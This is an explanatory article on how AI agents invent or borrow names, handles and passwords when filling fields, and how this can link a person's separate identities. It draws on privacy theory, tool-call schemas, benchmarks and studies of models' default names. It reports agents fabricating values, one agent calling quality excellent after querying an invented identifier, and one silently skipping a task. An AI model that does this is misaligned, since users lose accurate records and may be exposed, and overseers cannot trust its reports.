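# Names and Handles That AI Agents Invent, and How They Can Link Separate Identities

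## What is an invented identifier, and what makes two records linkable?

An invented identifier is a name, username, email address or similar label that an AI agent made up and that nobody requested. An agent is a language model that uses tools to fill in web forms, write files and run programs for somebody. These tasks often involve fields, which are slots that take one value each, and many fields are for identifying a person, such as the username on a sign-up form or the author line in a configuration file. An agent that has no value for such a field can make one up. Usman (2026) found in *PhantomFill* that models which correctly report missing data in free text will invent an answer when a field is required. The fields in that study covered things like customers' mood, so it doesn't establish whether models do the same with names.

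A made-up name matters more than most made-up values because other people use names to sort records. When the same name appears in two places, an outsider may conclude that one person is behind both. The outsider may then have found a connection that the person tried to hide, or may have mistaken two people for one.

### Two projects and one optional field

Joan Pickett is an imaginary programmer with two projects. She publishes railtimes, a library for reading railway timetables, under her legal name, and her employer knows about it. She publishes quietphone, which finds stalking software on phones, as "fencepost". People who install such software on a partner's phone have reasons to dislike quietphone, and she doesn't want them to learn where she works.

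One agent helps her with both. While preparing a release of quietphone, it reaches an optional field named "maintainer" in the package's metadata, the small file that describes a package to the site distributing it. The fill is what the agent puts in that field, and there are five kinds.

| Kind of fill | What quietphone's maintainer field holds | Where the value came from |
|---|---|---|
| Supplied | fencepost | Joan told the agent to write it |
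| Borrowed | Joan Pickett, with her work email | The agent found it in her computer's settings, in its memory of earlier sessions or in the files of railtimes |
| Invented | Peter Hallam, or quietphone-dev | The agent made it up |
| Placeholder | unknown, or an address at example.com | The agent wrote a value that openly stands for no value |
| Blank | nothing | The agent skipped the field |

Only the supplied fill is Joan's decision. The rest are the agent's, and the form didn't force it to write Peter Hallam, because it would have accepted an empty field. Even when a field is required, the agent doesn't have to invent a value. *Fara-1.5* (2026), a paper on training agents to operate a computer, shows an agent filling in a feedback form for a simulated user. The user has given the ratings and permission to submit, but no answer to a required question about how Olga Petrova could improve.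 The agent asks what comment to enter, types the user's supplied answer word for word and submits the form. This single run shows that an agent can ask for a missing value, but not how often agents do.

Fictitious values are not always invented identifiers. *SpiderSapien* (2026) describes a web crawler that looks for security holes, and its prompt includes the instruction "Randomly generate realistic values to test." The model picks the particular names, but the tool's designers decided to use fake names, and the forms exist to be tested. Joan, in contrast, did not ask for fake names.

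The borrowed fill is harder to judge because a value that is real and belongs to Joan looks like a careful answer. The agent has just put her work address on the page of the project that she keeps apart from her name. She may well have stored the address on her computer so that programs would use it, but she stored it for some purposes and not others.

### What unlinkability means

The usual definitions come from a glossary, *A terminology for talking about privacy by data minimization* (Pfitzmann and Hansen, 2010). Pfitzmann and Hansen call two items, which can be messages, actions or people, unlinkable for an attacker who cannot sufficiently distinguish whether they are related. They wrote about people sending messages over a network, but expected the terms to apply in other settings, such as to customers in an online shop. Applying the terms to package pages that an agent wrote is a similar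 extension and is not based on tests of agents.

In their simple example, two messages are unlinkable if, to an attacker, the probability that the same person sent both is close to one divided by the number of possible senders. Likewise, if any of *n* programmers could equally well have published either railtimes or quietphone, and an observer knows nothing else, the chance that one person published both is 1/*n*.

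Alongside this the glossary has a measure of change, the "unlinkability delta", which compares what the attacker knows after looking with what the attacker knew before. Write *S* for "these two records have the same owner" and *E* for everything the observer has seen. The delta is zero when

P(*S* | *E*) = P(*S*),

that is, when the observer can tell no better than before whether the records belong together. This comparative sense is the useful one for fills, since one field seldom settles the matter alone. Two records are linkable, then, when an observer can tell better than before that they have the same owner. How much better depends largely on how rare the shared value is, which researchers who match records express in bits as a match weight.

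Two identities can still be linkable when the delta is zero. If a colleague knows that Joan is fencepost before the agent starts, leaving the maintainer field blank keeps the delta at zero but doesn't undo what the colleague knows. Pfitzmann and Hansen point out this case.

The glossary also assumes that attackers forget nothing, so observation can only reduce unlinkability. It allows an exception that fits invented identifiers rather well. Misinformation, meaning wrong information usually given without intent to mislead, can leave an attacker less sure of what is true. Suppose an observer already suspects Joan of writing quietphone, then finds Peter Hallam listed as its maintainer. The suspicion probably weakens, but it returns stronger if the agent also writes Peter Hallam into railtimes. So an invented identifier can lead an observer away from the owner or towards her, depending on where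 else it appears. A borrowed identifier doesn't have this ambiguity, because correct personal data, according to the glossary, always provide some linkability.

### Why reuse matters more than whether the name is real

A pseudonym is a label that stands for a person without stating the legal name. Pfitzmann and Hansen arrange pseudonyms by how widely the holder uses them:

- A person pseudonym stands in for its holder in many contexts, as a nickname or a mobile phone number does.
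- A role pseudonym covers one capacity, such as being a customer, whoever the holder is dealing with.
- A relationship pseudonym covers one communication partner, in whatever capacity.
- A role-relationship pseudonym covers one capacity with one partner.
- A transaction pseudonym serves once, like the random transaction numbers of online banking.

Unlinkability increases from the first type to the last, except that role and relationship pseudonyms are not ranked against each other. The handle "fencepost" began as a role pseudonym, for Joan as the author of quietphone. If she also signs forum posts with it and opens a chess account under it, it becomes closer to a person pseudonym, and anyone who finds one of these uses can find the others.

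The ordering doesn't depend on whether the label looks like a real name. Peter Hallam is a transaction pseudonym if it appears on one release of quietphone and never again, while a string of random letters links Joan's two projects if it appears in both. Even a legal name would link nothing if it appeared in only one record. Legal names are dangerous to borrow because their holders have used them since birth, on payslips, diplomas and tenancy agreements, and a borrowed name can be linked to all of those records. Cooper (2013), in *Privacy Considerations for Internet Protocols*, a guide for people who design internet standards, warns that persistent use of one email address likewise lets recipients and observers correlate everything a sender does with it.

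An invented identifier can therefore be as safe as leaving the field blank. Pfitzmann and Hansen write that anonymity is strongest when someone gives no identifying information at all, and that a transaction pseudonym used only once is equally strong, provided neither the context nor the pseudonym itself gives anything away. A random string meets this condition, but a nickname may reveal whom its owner admires. The handle quietphone-dev repeats only what the page already shows, while jpickett-dev would nearly identify Joan, and an agent with her other files open could compose either. There is also no guarantee that an identifier will be used only once. An agent with a memory could make up a maintainer for quietphone on Monday, find the name in its notes on Tuesday, and use it again for railtimes.

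The same few placeholders turn up everywhere, but they do little harm because so many people share them. Cooper describes an internet telephony arrangement in which a caller asks a trusted intermediary to withhold their identity, and the recipient sees the name "Anonymous" with an address that ends in "invalid". Every caller who uses this option through that intermediary shows the same value, so the value doesn't identify any one of them, though other parts of the message may still do so. An ordinary-looking name shared by two people protects them much less, because the context usually shows which of them is meant.

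### Linking two records and identifying their owner

Linking two records means concluding that they have the same owner. This is possible without identifying the owner, which means learning who they are. MDN's *Privacy threat modeling*, a guide for web developers, gives the example of a news site that uses one analytics identifier across its articles, forum and newsletter. Its readers never log in, but the operator can see which articles a reader opened, which comments they posted and which emails they looked at. This gives the operator a detailed profile of the reader, but not their name. LINDDUN, a widely used method for finding privacy problems in a design, also lists linking and identifying as separate threats.

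In practice, linking often leads to identifying. *Evaluating the Efficacy of LINDDUN GO for Privacy Threat Modeling*, by Langthaler, Eibl and colleagues, applied a card-based version of the method to a shared charging station for electric cars. It found a matching identifying threat for each linking threat, because the meter data included the meters' identifiers. Joan is in a similar position. If she had published both projects under pseudonyms, a link between them would show that one programmer used both handles, without identifying her. But railtimes carries her legal name, so any correct link between the two projects identifies her as the author of quietphone, even if the value that linked them was invented.

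The link may also be false, meaning that the records have different owners. Suppose a second agent, working for someone Joan has never met, also makes up the name Peter Hallam and writes it into that person's project. An observer who compares the two packages has the same evidence as if Joan had written both, and cannot tell from the matching name whether the link is true or false. There may also be a real Peter Hallam, who gets both the credit for quietphone and the hostility of its enemies. Cooper treats this as a threat in its own right, called misattribution, and gives the example of a website that blocks an internet address because of one abusive user and shuts out everyone else who shares it.

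European guidance on anonymisation, which determines when data fall outside the EU's privacy law, lists linkability as one of three dangers. The other two are singling out (isolating one person's record within a set) and inference (working out something further about a person). The European Data Protection Board, which issues such guidance, reworked the three in its *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), a draft open for consultation until 30 October 2026. Data are likely to pass the draft's "No Linkage" test if nobody has recorded the information elsewhere and it does not correlate with similar information about the same person in other contexts. A maintainer name that recurs across packages would probably not meet these conditions.

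If data fails the test, whoever assesses it must then check whether the linked records lead to a person. Linked records can still count as anonymous if they pass all three tests afresh. But the EDPB sets a low bar for being identified. It is enough that someone could realistically pick a person out from others in some setting and then treat that person differently. A programmer known only as fencepost might therefore count as identified even if nobody learns the name Pickett.

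### What an observer gets to see

Whether two records can be linked depends on what the observer can see. An observer here is anyone who sees the records and tries to work out which belong together. Anyone with a browser can open quietphone's package page and read the maintainer field. If the source code is public, they can also read its commits, the saved changes that make up a project's history. Each commit carries an author's name, an email address and a time. On a site with a sign-up form, other users typically see the username, while the operator also receives the email address and perhaps a phone number.

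The operator is an observer too. Cooper counts the recipients of a communication and the intermediaries who carry it among those who can collect and combine data, even though they are entitled to receive it. For Joan, that would include the company that runs her agent, if it stores her sessions, because her work on both projects passes through its machines. Hardly anyone else can see what she typed to the agent, what the agent remembers or her computer's settings. A borrowed fill publishes a value taken from this private information.

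The boundary can also move, as when a leak gives an outsider sign-up details that only an operator held. The EDPB advises leaving a safety margin for such changes. It also expects AI agents to reduce the time and cost of gathering and combining scattered public information, so the stranger comparing maintainer fields across thousands of packages could be one of these agents.

A record almost never shows how a value got there. If a field is blank or says "unknown", readers can see that the information is missing. But a reader who finds the name Peter Hallam on a package page cannot tell whether the owner supplied it, the agent took it from a file, or the agent made it up. The reader will most likely take it as a fact about whoever wrote the program.

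## Why do agents fill fields for which they were given no value?

Agents do most of their work through tool calls, which are short structured messages that name a program and give values for its fields. The format of these messages accounts for some of the made-up values, and training probably accounts for more, though the evidence for training's role is less direct.

### A tool call, step by step

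Suppose that Joan's agent publishes quietphone through a tool. The tool's developer describes it with a schema, a formal list of its fields and the type of value each one takes:

```json
{
  "name": "publish_release",
  "input_schema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "version":    {"type": "string"},
      "maintainer": {"type": "string", "minLength": 1},
      "homepage":   {"type": "string"}
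    },
    "required": ["version", "maintainer"]
  }
}
```

The service that runs the model puts this description into the model's prompt. According to Anthropic's *Define tools*, a guide for developers who build on the Claude models, the same prompt instructs the model to use the tools. The model then writes a value for each field. It writes copied and invented values in the same way, as text that fits, and nothing in the finished call distinguishes them. A validator compares the call with the schema, and if they match, the program runs.

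The package site would accept an empty maintainer field. This tool won't, because its developer put "maintainer" on the list of required fields.

| What the agent writes for "maintainer" | What the validator does |
|---|---|
| Nothing (it omits the field) | Rejects the call, because a required field is absent |
| null | Rejects the call, because null is not text |
| An empty string | Rejects the call, because the text is shorter than one character |
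| "unknown" | Accepts it |
| "Peter Hallam" | Accepts it |
| "fencepost" | Accepts it |

The schema accepts the placeholder as ordinary text, and the program will print it where a name belongs. The schema has no value that means "not given", which may be why the models in Usman's study invented answers for required fields. The developer could have let the model leave the name out by making the field optional or by allowing null as well as text. Sample calls may also help. Anthropic lets developers attach them to a tool, and one of its own samples omits an optional field to show the model when omission is normal.

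### What strict validation catches

Developers can ask for stricter checking, but it still checks only form. Anthropic's *Troubleshooting tool use* has an entry on Claude inventing parameters, which covers two faults. One is a field that does not exist in the schema, which strict mode prevents. The other is a value outside a fixed list of options, which Anthropic attributes to a missing strict mode or an overlong list. "Peter Hallam" has neither fault, because the field exists and its type, "string", allows any string. A fixed list of options would exclude the name, but nobody can list in advance every name that a maintainer might have.

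*The Semantic Training Gap* (2026) describes a factory agent, built on the model Qwen3-32B, that had twelve analytics tools whose text fields accepted anything. When someone asked for defect trends at the bonding station, the agent made up a plausible identifier, the database found no rows for it, and the agent reported that the station's quality was excellent. In a controlled experiment with 72 tool calls, the model fabricated 43% of the identifier values. That rate for industrial identifiers on one factory platform is weak evidence of how often agents make up names. But the same mechanism could also produce invented names, and the error would be even harder to notice in Joan's case, because entering a wrong maintainer still produces a published page, with no empty result to hint at the mistake.

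### When the model cannot ask first

An agent that lacks a value for a required field can ask the user for it before making the call. Developers can prevent this by forcing a tool call. Anthropic's default setting lets the model decide whether to use a tool, but two other settings require it to use one. With either of these, the service begins the model's reply as a tool call, so the model can't write a question or an explanation first, even if the prompt asks for one. It also skips the reasoning it might otherwise do before acting. If it doesn't know the maintainer's name, it can either put something in the field anyway or send a call that the validator will reject.

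*Beyond Function Calling* (2026), a benchmark of agents with unreliable tools, uses a prompt that requires the model to make a tool call and tells it never to invent missing arguments or IDs. The model can follow both instructions if the value it needs is in the request or in earlier results. Otherwise, it can't make a valid call without inventing a value.

Forced calls can explain only some inventions. They return an error on Anthropic's newest models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5. If an agent on one of these models makes up a maintainer, the message format did not prevent it from asking who the maintainer was.

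### Training data in which every call is complete

Models learn to write tool calls from examples, some of which come from pipelines that never leave out a required value. Min, Jung and colleagues (2025) published one such pipeline, with its prompts, in *GOAT*. They wanted to train open models to chain several calls without paying people to write examples.

The pipeline uses the documentation of a set of tools to work out which tool's output can serve as another's input. It then picks a chain of up to four tools, and a language model, Llama-3-70B-Instruct, writes and runs the calls in order. If an earlier result contains the value for a field, the prompt requires the model to copy it and forbids default values. A second prompt has the model fill in the parameters that are still missing with "appropriate values", using its judgment to choose realistic ones. Every required field must end up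 with a value, but optional fields may stay empty if no value suits. The model writes the user request last, after running the calls that supposedly answer it.

This process probably teaches a model to copy values from the user's request, not to make them up. For each call, Llama also writes a plain-language instruction that must state any value it didn't take from an earlier result. The pipeline then condenses these instructions into the user's request. If Llama makes up a customer's name, the name should usually appear in the request, where the model in training can copy it. An example could teach invention if the condensing step dropped the name, but Min and colleagues also mask the values during training so that the model doesn't learn particular ones.

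The training examples never show an agent stopping to ask for a value, which may matter more. Each has a request, a series of calls with their results, and a final answer.

On tasks that combine several tools, this training raised a small Llama model's accuracy at choosing tools from 9.7% to 59.4%, and its accuracy at complete calls, including values, from 2.9% to 26.5%. Min and colleagues did not measure how often the trained models invented values or asked for them, so *GOAT* doesn't show that complete data causes models to invent values. It is also an academic pipeline, so it doesn't establish what the large developers train on. Other pipelines do include questions. For example, *Simulating Complex Multi-Turn Tool Calling Interactions in Stateless Execution Environments* (2026) deletes a value from the user's request and adds an exchange in which the assistant asks for it.

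A check that rejects invented values may also reject honest blanks. *CAST* (2026), a paper on training tool-calling agents with the help of a critic, prompts the critic to reject any value that does not appear word for word in the permitted sources, so it would reject "Peter Hallam". But the prompt also tells the critic to treat every argument as required and to count an empty string, "N/A" and "unknown" as missing. The critic would therefore mark an agent wrong for writing "unknown" when it didn't know the maintainer.

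### Rewards for finishing the task

Models also learn from scores, and a score based only on the finished task may not penalize an invented value. *Calibration is the Bottleneck* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports this problem in the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), a public set of tests for tool use. In one group of 200 conversations, the user leaves out a value that a call requires, and the agent should ask for it. The user's next message supplies the value whether or not the agent asked, and the grader skips the turn in which the agent should have asked. One model called a tool with the made-up value "my_token", made the correct call once the real value arrived, and passed.

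On pass rate alone, xLAM-2-70b, a model specialised in tool calls, looks much better than GPT-5, even though it hardly ever asked a question. It asked in 8.5% of these conversations and passed 74.5% of them, so it passed at least 66% without asking anything. GPT-5 asked in 97.5% but passed only 41.0%, because it often went wrong later in the conversation.

If developers used such a score as a reward, training would not encourage a model to ask. It is unclear whether developers do this, and Zhao and colleagues could not tell which stage of training produced the differences. They did find that how often a model asks depends far more on its family than on its size. Four Qwen3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters asked in 78.5% to 84.0% of the conversations. Hammer-2.1-7B, a model specialized for tool use and about as large as the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3, asked in 0.5%.

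### How often models ask, guess or invent

Zhao and colleagues tested 26 models in all. Besides the conversations with a missing value, they used 200 in which the tool the agent needs is temporarily absent, so the agent should decline. The table shows the share of conversations in which a model responded correctly at least once.

| Model | Asked when a value was missing | Declined when the tool was absent |
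|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 97.5% | 40.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 91.0% | 26.0% |
| GLM 5.1 | 85.5% | 37.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 85.0% | 66.5% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 84.0% | 49.5% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 76.0% | 3.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 44.0% | 65.5% |
| Doubao-Seed-1.8 | 24.0% | 22.0% |
| xLAM-2-8b | 19.5% | 10.0% |

Most general-purpose models are much more likely to ask for a missing value than to decline a request when they lack the tool for it. One user told Qwen3-8B to fill up the car without saying how much fuel, and the model asked for the number of litres. When the refuelling tool was absent, it skipped the refuelling without saying so and started the engine. Zhao and colleagues suggest that asking a question is a natural part of conversation, whereas declining goes against training that rewards a model for making tool calls. GPT-5.4 was an exception and declined more often than it asked.

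This gap may matter for agents that work unattended. When nobody can answer a question, an agent that lacks a value has to leave the field empty or stop, and stopping is more like declining than asking. This is an inference, because the simulated users in these tests always replied.

Readers can't infer a fabrication rate by inverting the first column of the table, because a model that never asked may have skipped the step or looked the value up, and a question counts even if it came at the wrong moment. How often a model asks also depends on the setting. In 36 simulated customer-service conversations where the user held information back until asked, xLAM-2-8b asked every time.

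Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) used a stricter test in *UniACE*, running 15 models through seven existing benchmarks, including BFCL, with the same agent program throughout. Where a benchmark needed a judge, they used Gemini-3-Flash, which was also one of the models tested. For conversations with missing values, they told the judge to pass an agent that asked, used a reasonable default, inferred the value correctly from context or explained what was missing, and to fail one that invented a value. For BFCL's "relevance" tasks, the judge also had to fail any arbitrary string, date or ID that the user had not given, such as 1 January 2024 when the user had asked only for a flight to Paris.

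On the relevance tasks, Gemini-3-Flash and DeepSeek-V3.2 passed 75.0%, GPT-5-mini 43.8% and Qwen3-235B 37.5%. These scores count both invented values and badly chosen tools as failures, so a model can fail a task without inventing a value. The scores are all multiples of one sixteenth, which suggests that the set contains very few tasks. They also depend heavily on the set-up. Qwen3-30B-A3B scored 81.3% in BFCL's original version and 37.5% in Zhu and colleagues' version.

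The oldest and most direct experiment on missing values is in *Butterfly Effects in Toolchains* (Xiong, Huang and colleagues, 2025). The researchers collected 600 runs from each of four models and treated the initial correct behaviour as the standard. They then altered the inputs in 15 ways, including deleting from the user's request the last detail that a tool needed. They counted how often the model then filled in a value that departed from the task, and how often it left out something the task needed. For comparison, the last column shows wrong values after a change to the capitalisation of labels in the tools' results, which removed no information.

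| Model | Wrong value, last detail deleted | Value left out, last detail deleted | Wrong value, labels restyled |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 58.8% | 10.2% | 19.0% |
| ToolLLaMA-v2 | 55.2% | 5.0% | 0.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 50.5% | 9.2% | 20.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Plus | 44.3% | 2.8% | 6.8% |

Deleting the first detail gave similar figures, with wrong values in 42% to 58% of runs. Xiong and colleagues conclude that the models generated the missing values themselves. Some of these errors would have happened anyway, about 20 percentage points for the two GPT models (last column). Even so, all four models wrote a wrong value several times as often as they omitted the value.

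Some deletions did no damage. When a request mentioned "Japanese language (ja)" and lost the "ja", the model could still work out the code, and some models called another tool to find what was missing. Each run had a single user message, so a model that asked the user for a missing value would have got no answer. The figures therefore only cover what models did without further help from the user. The models date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

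### Values that an agent can properly work out

Some fields have no ready-made value in the agent's materials but still have a correct answer, so an agent should not leave them blank. *FormGym* (Toles, Singh and colleagues, 2025) tests agents on paperwork with 432 fields across 55 documents, including car-loan applications. The agent receives a profile of single facts about the applicant, such as a first name and a postal code. It has to assemble an address from several facts and work out a middle initial from a name. On two banking forms, it must calculate some entries from others.

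Other benchmarks have different rules about which values an agent may infer. *Multi-Mission Tool Bench* (2025) lets an agent deduce a start or end time from its surroundings, but has it ask for identifiers such as a product ID, because the ID doesn't follow from the product's name. *EVA-Bench* (2026), a test of voice agents, accepts simple sums and standard codes, so an agent may change a caller's "Chicago O'Hare" to ORD. The critic in *CAST* accepts neither, because it requires the exact text. The same value could therefore count as fabricated in one test and properly derived in another, so the rates from different tests are not comparable.

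A username is like the product ID. Neither Joan's legal name nor quietphone's code determines which username she would want, though an agent could easily make up one that looks derived, such as jpickett-dev.

These rules have a larger gap for borrowed identifiers. *EVA-Bench* tells its judge to call a value fabricated only if it can't be traced to any source, such as the user's statements or earlier tool results. If Joan's agent reads her legal name in the files of railtimes and writes it into quietphone's maintainer field, the name has a source. It also appears word for word in an earlier result, which is what the critic in *CAST* looks for. Both tests would probably pass the fill that does Joan the most harm, because neither checks whether a value belongs in the project.

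### Whether any test isolates identity fields

All these tests count values that are wrong or have no source, but none reports a separate rate for fields that identify a person. Xiong and colleagues give regions, times and IDs as examples of wrong values. Zhao and colleagues give examples such as "my_token" and "card123", which are closer to the passwords that agents sometimes choose than to names.

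Zhu and colleagues come closer in their memory tests, where an agent keeps records such as user profiles. The judge must fail an agent that invents personal details, but it gives the same failing mark for a missing field or a wrong function, so the score doesn't show how many failures were due to invented details.

*FormGym* includes many identity fields, such as the names and addresses on loan applications. But to avoid giving agents credit for fields they never touched, Toles and colleagues don't score fields that should stay empty, so writing a made-up name in one doesn't lower an agent's score. Most of the recorded errors involved text placed in the wrong part of the page. When Toles and colleagues gave the models the exact position of each field, GPT-4o filled in 77% correctly and Claude 3.7 82%. They mention one identity fill in passing. On a banking form, GPT-4o suggested that the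 user query the database herself, then signed "Your Name" at the bottom of the page.

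## What do models produce when they invent a name, handle or password?

Researchers have not measured how agents fill identity fields, but several have asked models directly for names or passwords and counted the answers. The models repeated themselves a great deal, and some names were so common that two agents working for strangers could easily invent the same one. A default name is one that a model produces far more often than chance when asked to make up a name.

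### How to measure repetition

For *Vibe Password Generation*, the security company Irregular prompted Claude Opus 4.6 with "Please generate a password" 50 times, each time in a new conversation. The model produced 30 distinct passwords, and one of them, `G7$kL9#mQ2&xP4!w`, appeared 18 times.

Three quantities describe this kind of repetition. In each, *p* is the probability that the model gives a particular answer, and the sums run over all possible answers.

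- Shannon entropy, −Σ *p* log₂ *p*, is the average surprise of an answer, in bits. A fair choice among *n* answers has an entropy of log₂ *n*, so a model with 3 bits of entropy is about as unpredictable as a fair choice among eight answers.
- Min-entropy, −log₂ of the largest *p*, depends only on the commonest answer. It measures how easily someone could guess the answer at the first attempt.
- The coincidence probability, Σ *p*², is the chance that two independent requests get the same answer.

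The coincidence probability matters most for linking records, because it is the chance that two unconnected agents write the same value.

The most common password made up 36% of the answers, which gives a min-entropy of −log₂ 0.36, or about 1.5 bits. If 36% is its true rate, two independent requests will both return it with a probability of 0.36², or 13%, and matches on other passwords can only raise the overall chance of a match. Counting matches directly gives nearly the same figure, since 156 of the 1,225 possible pairs among the 50 answers match, or 12.7%.

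A random 16-character password would have about 98 bits of entropy and would practically never repeat. Irregular estimated that Claude's passwords have 27 bits, by adding up the estimated entropy at each character position. This is probably much too high, because it treats the positions as independent, when each character the model chooses depends on the ones before it. If 2²⁷ passwords were equally likely, 50 requests would almost certainly have produced 50 different ones.

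Of the first passwords in GPT-5.2's 50 responses, only two were identical, but 20 began with the same seven characters, `vQ7!mZ2`. Two people who relied on GPT-5.2 would therefore rarely get the same password, though a reader could recognise where both came from. Irregular found dozens of results when it searched GitHub, a site where programmers publish code, for short password fragments typical of Claude or Gemini. Such a fragment points to the model that wrote the file but does little to identify the file's owner, because thousands of people may use the same model.

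Raising the temperature, a setting that controls how often a model picks less likely text, did not help much. At zero, all ten passwords were Claude's most common one, and at its maximum of 1.0, two of ten still were. The main test ran at 0.7, a value filled in by the coding agent that wrote the test script. The researchers at Irregular did not notice this at first.

### Default names

Voss ran a similar test on names in *AI Names*, after Claude had repeatedly given fictional characters Voss's own surname. Voss at first suspected that Claude had access to the name, but a web search showed that other people were getting "Voss" too. Voss asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 for the name of a character in a novel, 100 times for each of several roles. The last two columns of the table are calculated from Voss's published counts.

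| Role | Commonest answer | Share | Min-entropy | Chance that two answers match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A software developer | Marcus Chen | 100% | 0 bits | 100% |
| A woman living in York, UK | Eleanor Hartley | 50% | 1.0 bits | 29% |
| A spaceship pilot | Kira Voss | 31% | 1.7 bits | 14% |
| A travelling wizard | Aldric Wayfarer | 18% | 2.5 bits | 5% |
| A plumber | Mario Castellano | 17% | 2.6 bits | 5% |
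| The protagonist | Mara Chen | 11% | 3.2 bits | 3% |

The result for software developers doesn't prove that Sonnet 4.5 always picks Marcus Chen, since a model that picked it 97% of the time would still do so 100 times in a row about one time in twenty. The maintainer of quietphone is a software developer, so a real agent might well have written Marcus Chen where Joan's imaginary one wrote Peter Hallam. That is an inference, because the result comes from a request about a novel and not from an agent filling in a field in a package.

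In *Marcus, Marcus, Marcus!*, Smith used a format closer to a tool call. He told five Claude models to choose a given name at random and return it in a field called "name". Across 37,500 trials, half for male names and half for female ones, Marcus made up 23.6% of the male answers and Amara 14.3% of the female ones.

The pooled answers included 1,680 different names, but their entropy was 7.1 bits, the same as picking at random from about 137 equally likely names. About one of those bits comes from the design, because Smith asked for male names in half the trials and female names in the other half, and hardly any name appeared in both. Entropy also understates how often two answers match. With 137 equally likely names, two answers would match 0.7% of the time, but Marcus and Amara alone bring the rate in the pooled answers to at least 1.9%.

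Each model's names varied less than the pooled names, because the models had different favourites. Sonnet 4.5 had 4.47 bits of entropy, equivalent to about 22 equally likely names. The two newer models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, had about 6.3 bits each, or about 79 names. A fixed prompt narrowed the choice further. Smith tested 360 combinations of model and prompt, about 100 times each, and nine of them gave the same name every time. Opus 4.5 answered "Marcus" in all 100 trials when asked plainly for a random male name.

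### Names in generated stories

Models also reuse a few names when they write stories, even when the prompt doesn't ask for a name. Hamilton and Mimno (2026), in *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, collected 20,000 stories from four models using five bare prompts such as "Write a story". Elias appeared in 26.5% of the stories, Mara in 16.7% and Elara in 13.1%.

Each name came mostly from one model. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite wrote "Elias" 10,752 times per million words, while Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote it 9 times. "Mara" came mainly from GPT-5.4-Mini, and "Elara" from OLMo, an open model whose training data are public.

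Elias was about 900 times as frequent in the generated stories as in a collection of 2,700 contemporary novels, so popularity alone does not explain these names. Hamilton and Mimno searched OLMo 3's training data for the source and found little. Of the 78,958 stories used in its later training, only 3,053 contained any of the 11 words most typical of generated stories, a list that includes these three names and words such as "lighthouse". The share was 3.0% in the data for imitating examples, 8.0% in the data for training on preferences and 10.9% in the data for training on rewards. They conclude that a small set of examples can have a disproportionate effect, but they did not test this by retraining a model without those examples.

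Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026), in *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction*, measured the coincidence probability, which is the chance that two characters drawn at random from one model's stories have the same name. They had 20 models write 44,782 stories in four languages around five pictograms, using methods meant to reduce repetition for some of the stories. Without those methods, the probability averaged 7.3%, excluding one model that seldom named its characters. It was 18.8% for Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and 1.4% for a small Qwen model that saw the pictograms as images.

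In the English stories, 18.0% of the named characters were called Elara. By comparison, Jacob, the most popular name in the US birth register for 2008, had a share of 0.7%. In all four model families where Mozo Quesada and colleagues could compare versions with and without reasoning, the version that reasoned before writing repeated names slightly more.

A default can also be a full name. 404 Media's *Chatbots Keep Telling Stories About Lighthouse Keeper 'Elias Thorne'* (2026) reports that the name has spread from chatbots to self-published books. Daniel May, a software engineer, found on Google Trends that people were not searching for the name until late 2025.

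### How defaults differ between models and releases

*The Ghost Couple* (Brzozowski and Chung, 2026) has the most detailed comparison of models over time. They asked nine releases of Claude, about ten of GPT and one of Gemini for fictional experts, mostly scientists, and searched the answers for particular full names. They used one set of 30 prompts to request a single expert and another set of 30 to request two.

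Each model family had its own default name. Gemini 2.5 Flash named its single expert Aris Thorne in 93% of answers. Claude's default was Elena Vasquez, which peaked at 67% in one release, and GPT's was Elara Voss, at 23%. Brzozowski and Chung also found some of these names listed as authors in academic repositories.

The next table gives their results for Claude, in order of release. The column "Both, if independent" multiplies the two columns before it.

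| Release | Elena Vasquez, one expert | Elena Vasquez, two experts | Marcus Chen, two experts | Both, if independent | Both, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4 | 66% | 60% | 30% | 18% | 23% |
| Opus 4 | 30% | 37% | 27% | 10% | 20% |
| Opus 4.1 | 16% | 23% | 20% | 5% | 13% |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 6% | 20% | 10% | 2% | 10% |
| Haiku 4.5 | 23% | 27% | 23% | 6% | 10% |
| Opus 4.5 | 30% | 13% | 10% | 1% | 3% |
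| Opus 4.6 | 23% | 13% | 3% | under 1% | 3% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 6% | 7% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Opus 4.7 | 10% | 7% | 3% | under 1% | 3% |

The paper's text and tables do not always agree. The highest rate for the name Elena Vasquez is 66% in one table and 67% in another, both rounded from 20 answers in 30, but the text also gives 73%, which would be 22 answers. The text describes the name's decline as monotonic, or never reversing, but in the table its rate falls to 6% in Sonnet 4.5 and is back up to 30% in Opus 4.5.

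Small samples could account for some of these swings. Two answers in 30 are compatible with a true rate from about 1% to 22%. The drop from 20 answers with Sonnet 4 to 2 with Sonnet 4.5 is too large to be chance. The decline across the Opus releases, which went from 30% to 16%, 30%, 23% and 10%, is much less certain.

Brzozowski and Chung interpret the decline as active suppression by Anthropic, but the rates alone cannot show why it happened. A change in training data could also have displaced the name. An earlier Claude default, Elena Rodriguez, had already disappeared in a similar way. It still appeared in 16% of Opus 4's answers but was gone within months. The tables for Claude track only a few names, so they don't show whether another default has replaced Elena Vasquez.

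### Whether default names come in pairs

Brzozowski and Chung also claim that models produce certain pairs of names far more often than chance would predict. Their main example is Elena Vasquez and Marcus Chen. The table supports a weaker version of this claim.

Sonnet 4 produced the pair most often, in seven of 30 answers, but this is weak evidence that the names go together. Each name was so common in its answers that both would appear by chance in 18% of them, or between five and six. Chance alone would produce an overlap of seven or more nearly one time in five.

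The evidence that the names appear together more often than chance is stronger for Opus 4, which had six joint appearances when three would be expected. An overlap of that size would happen by chance only about 1.5% of the time. Across all nine releases, the table has 26 joint appearances, about twice the 13 or so expected from the names' individual rates if they appeared independently.

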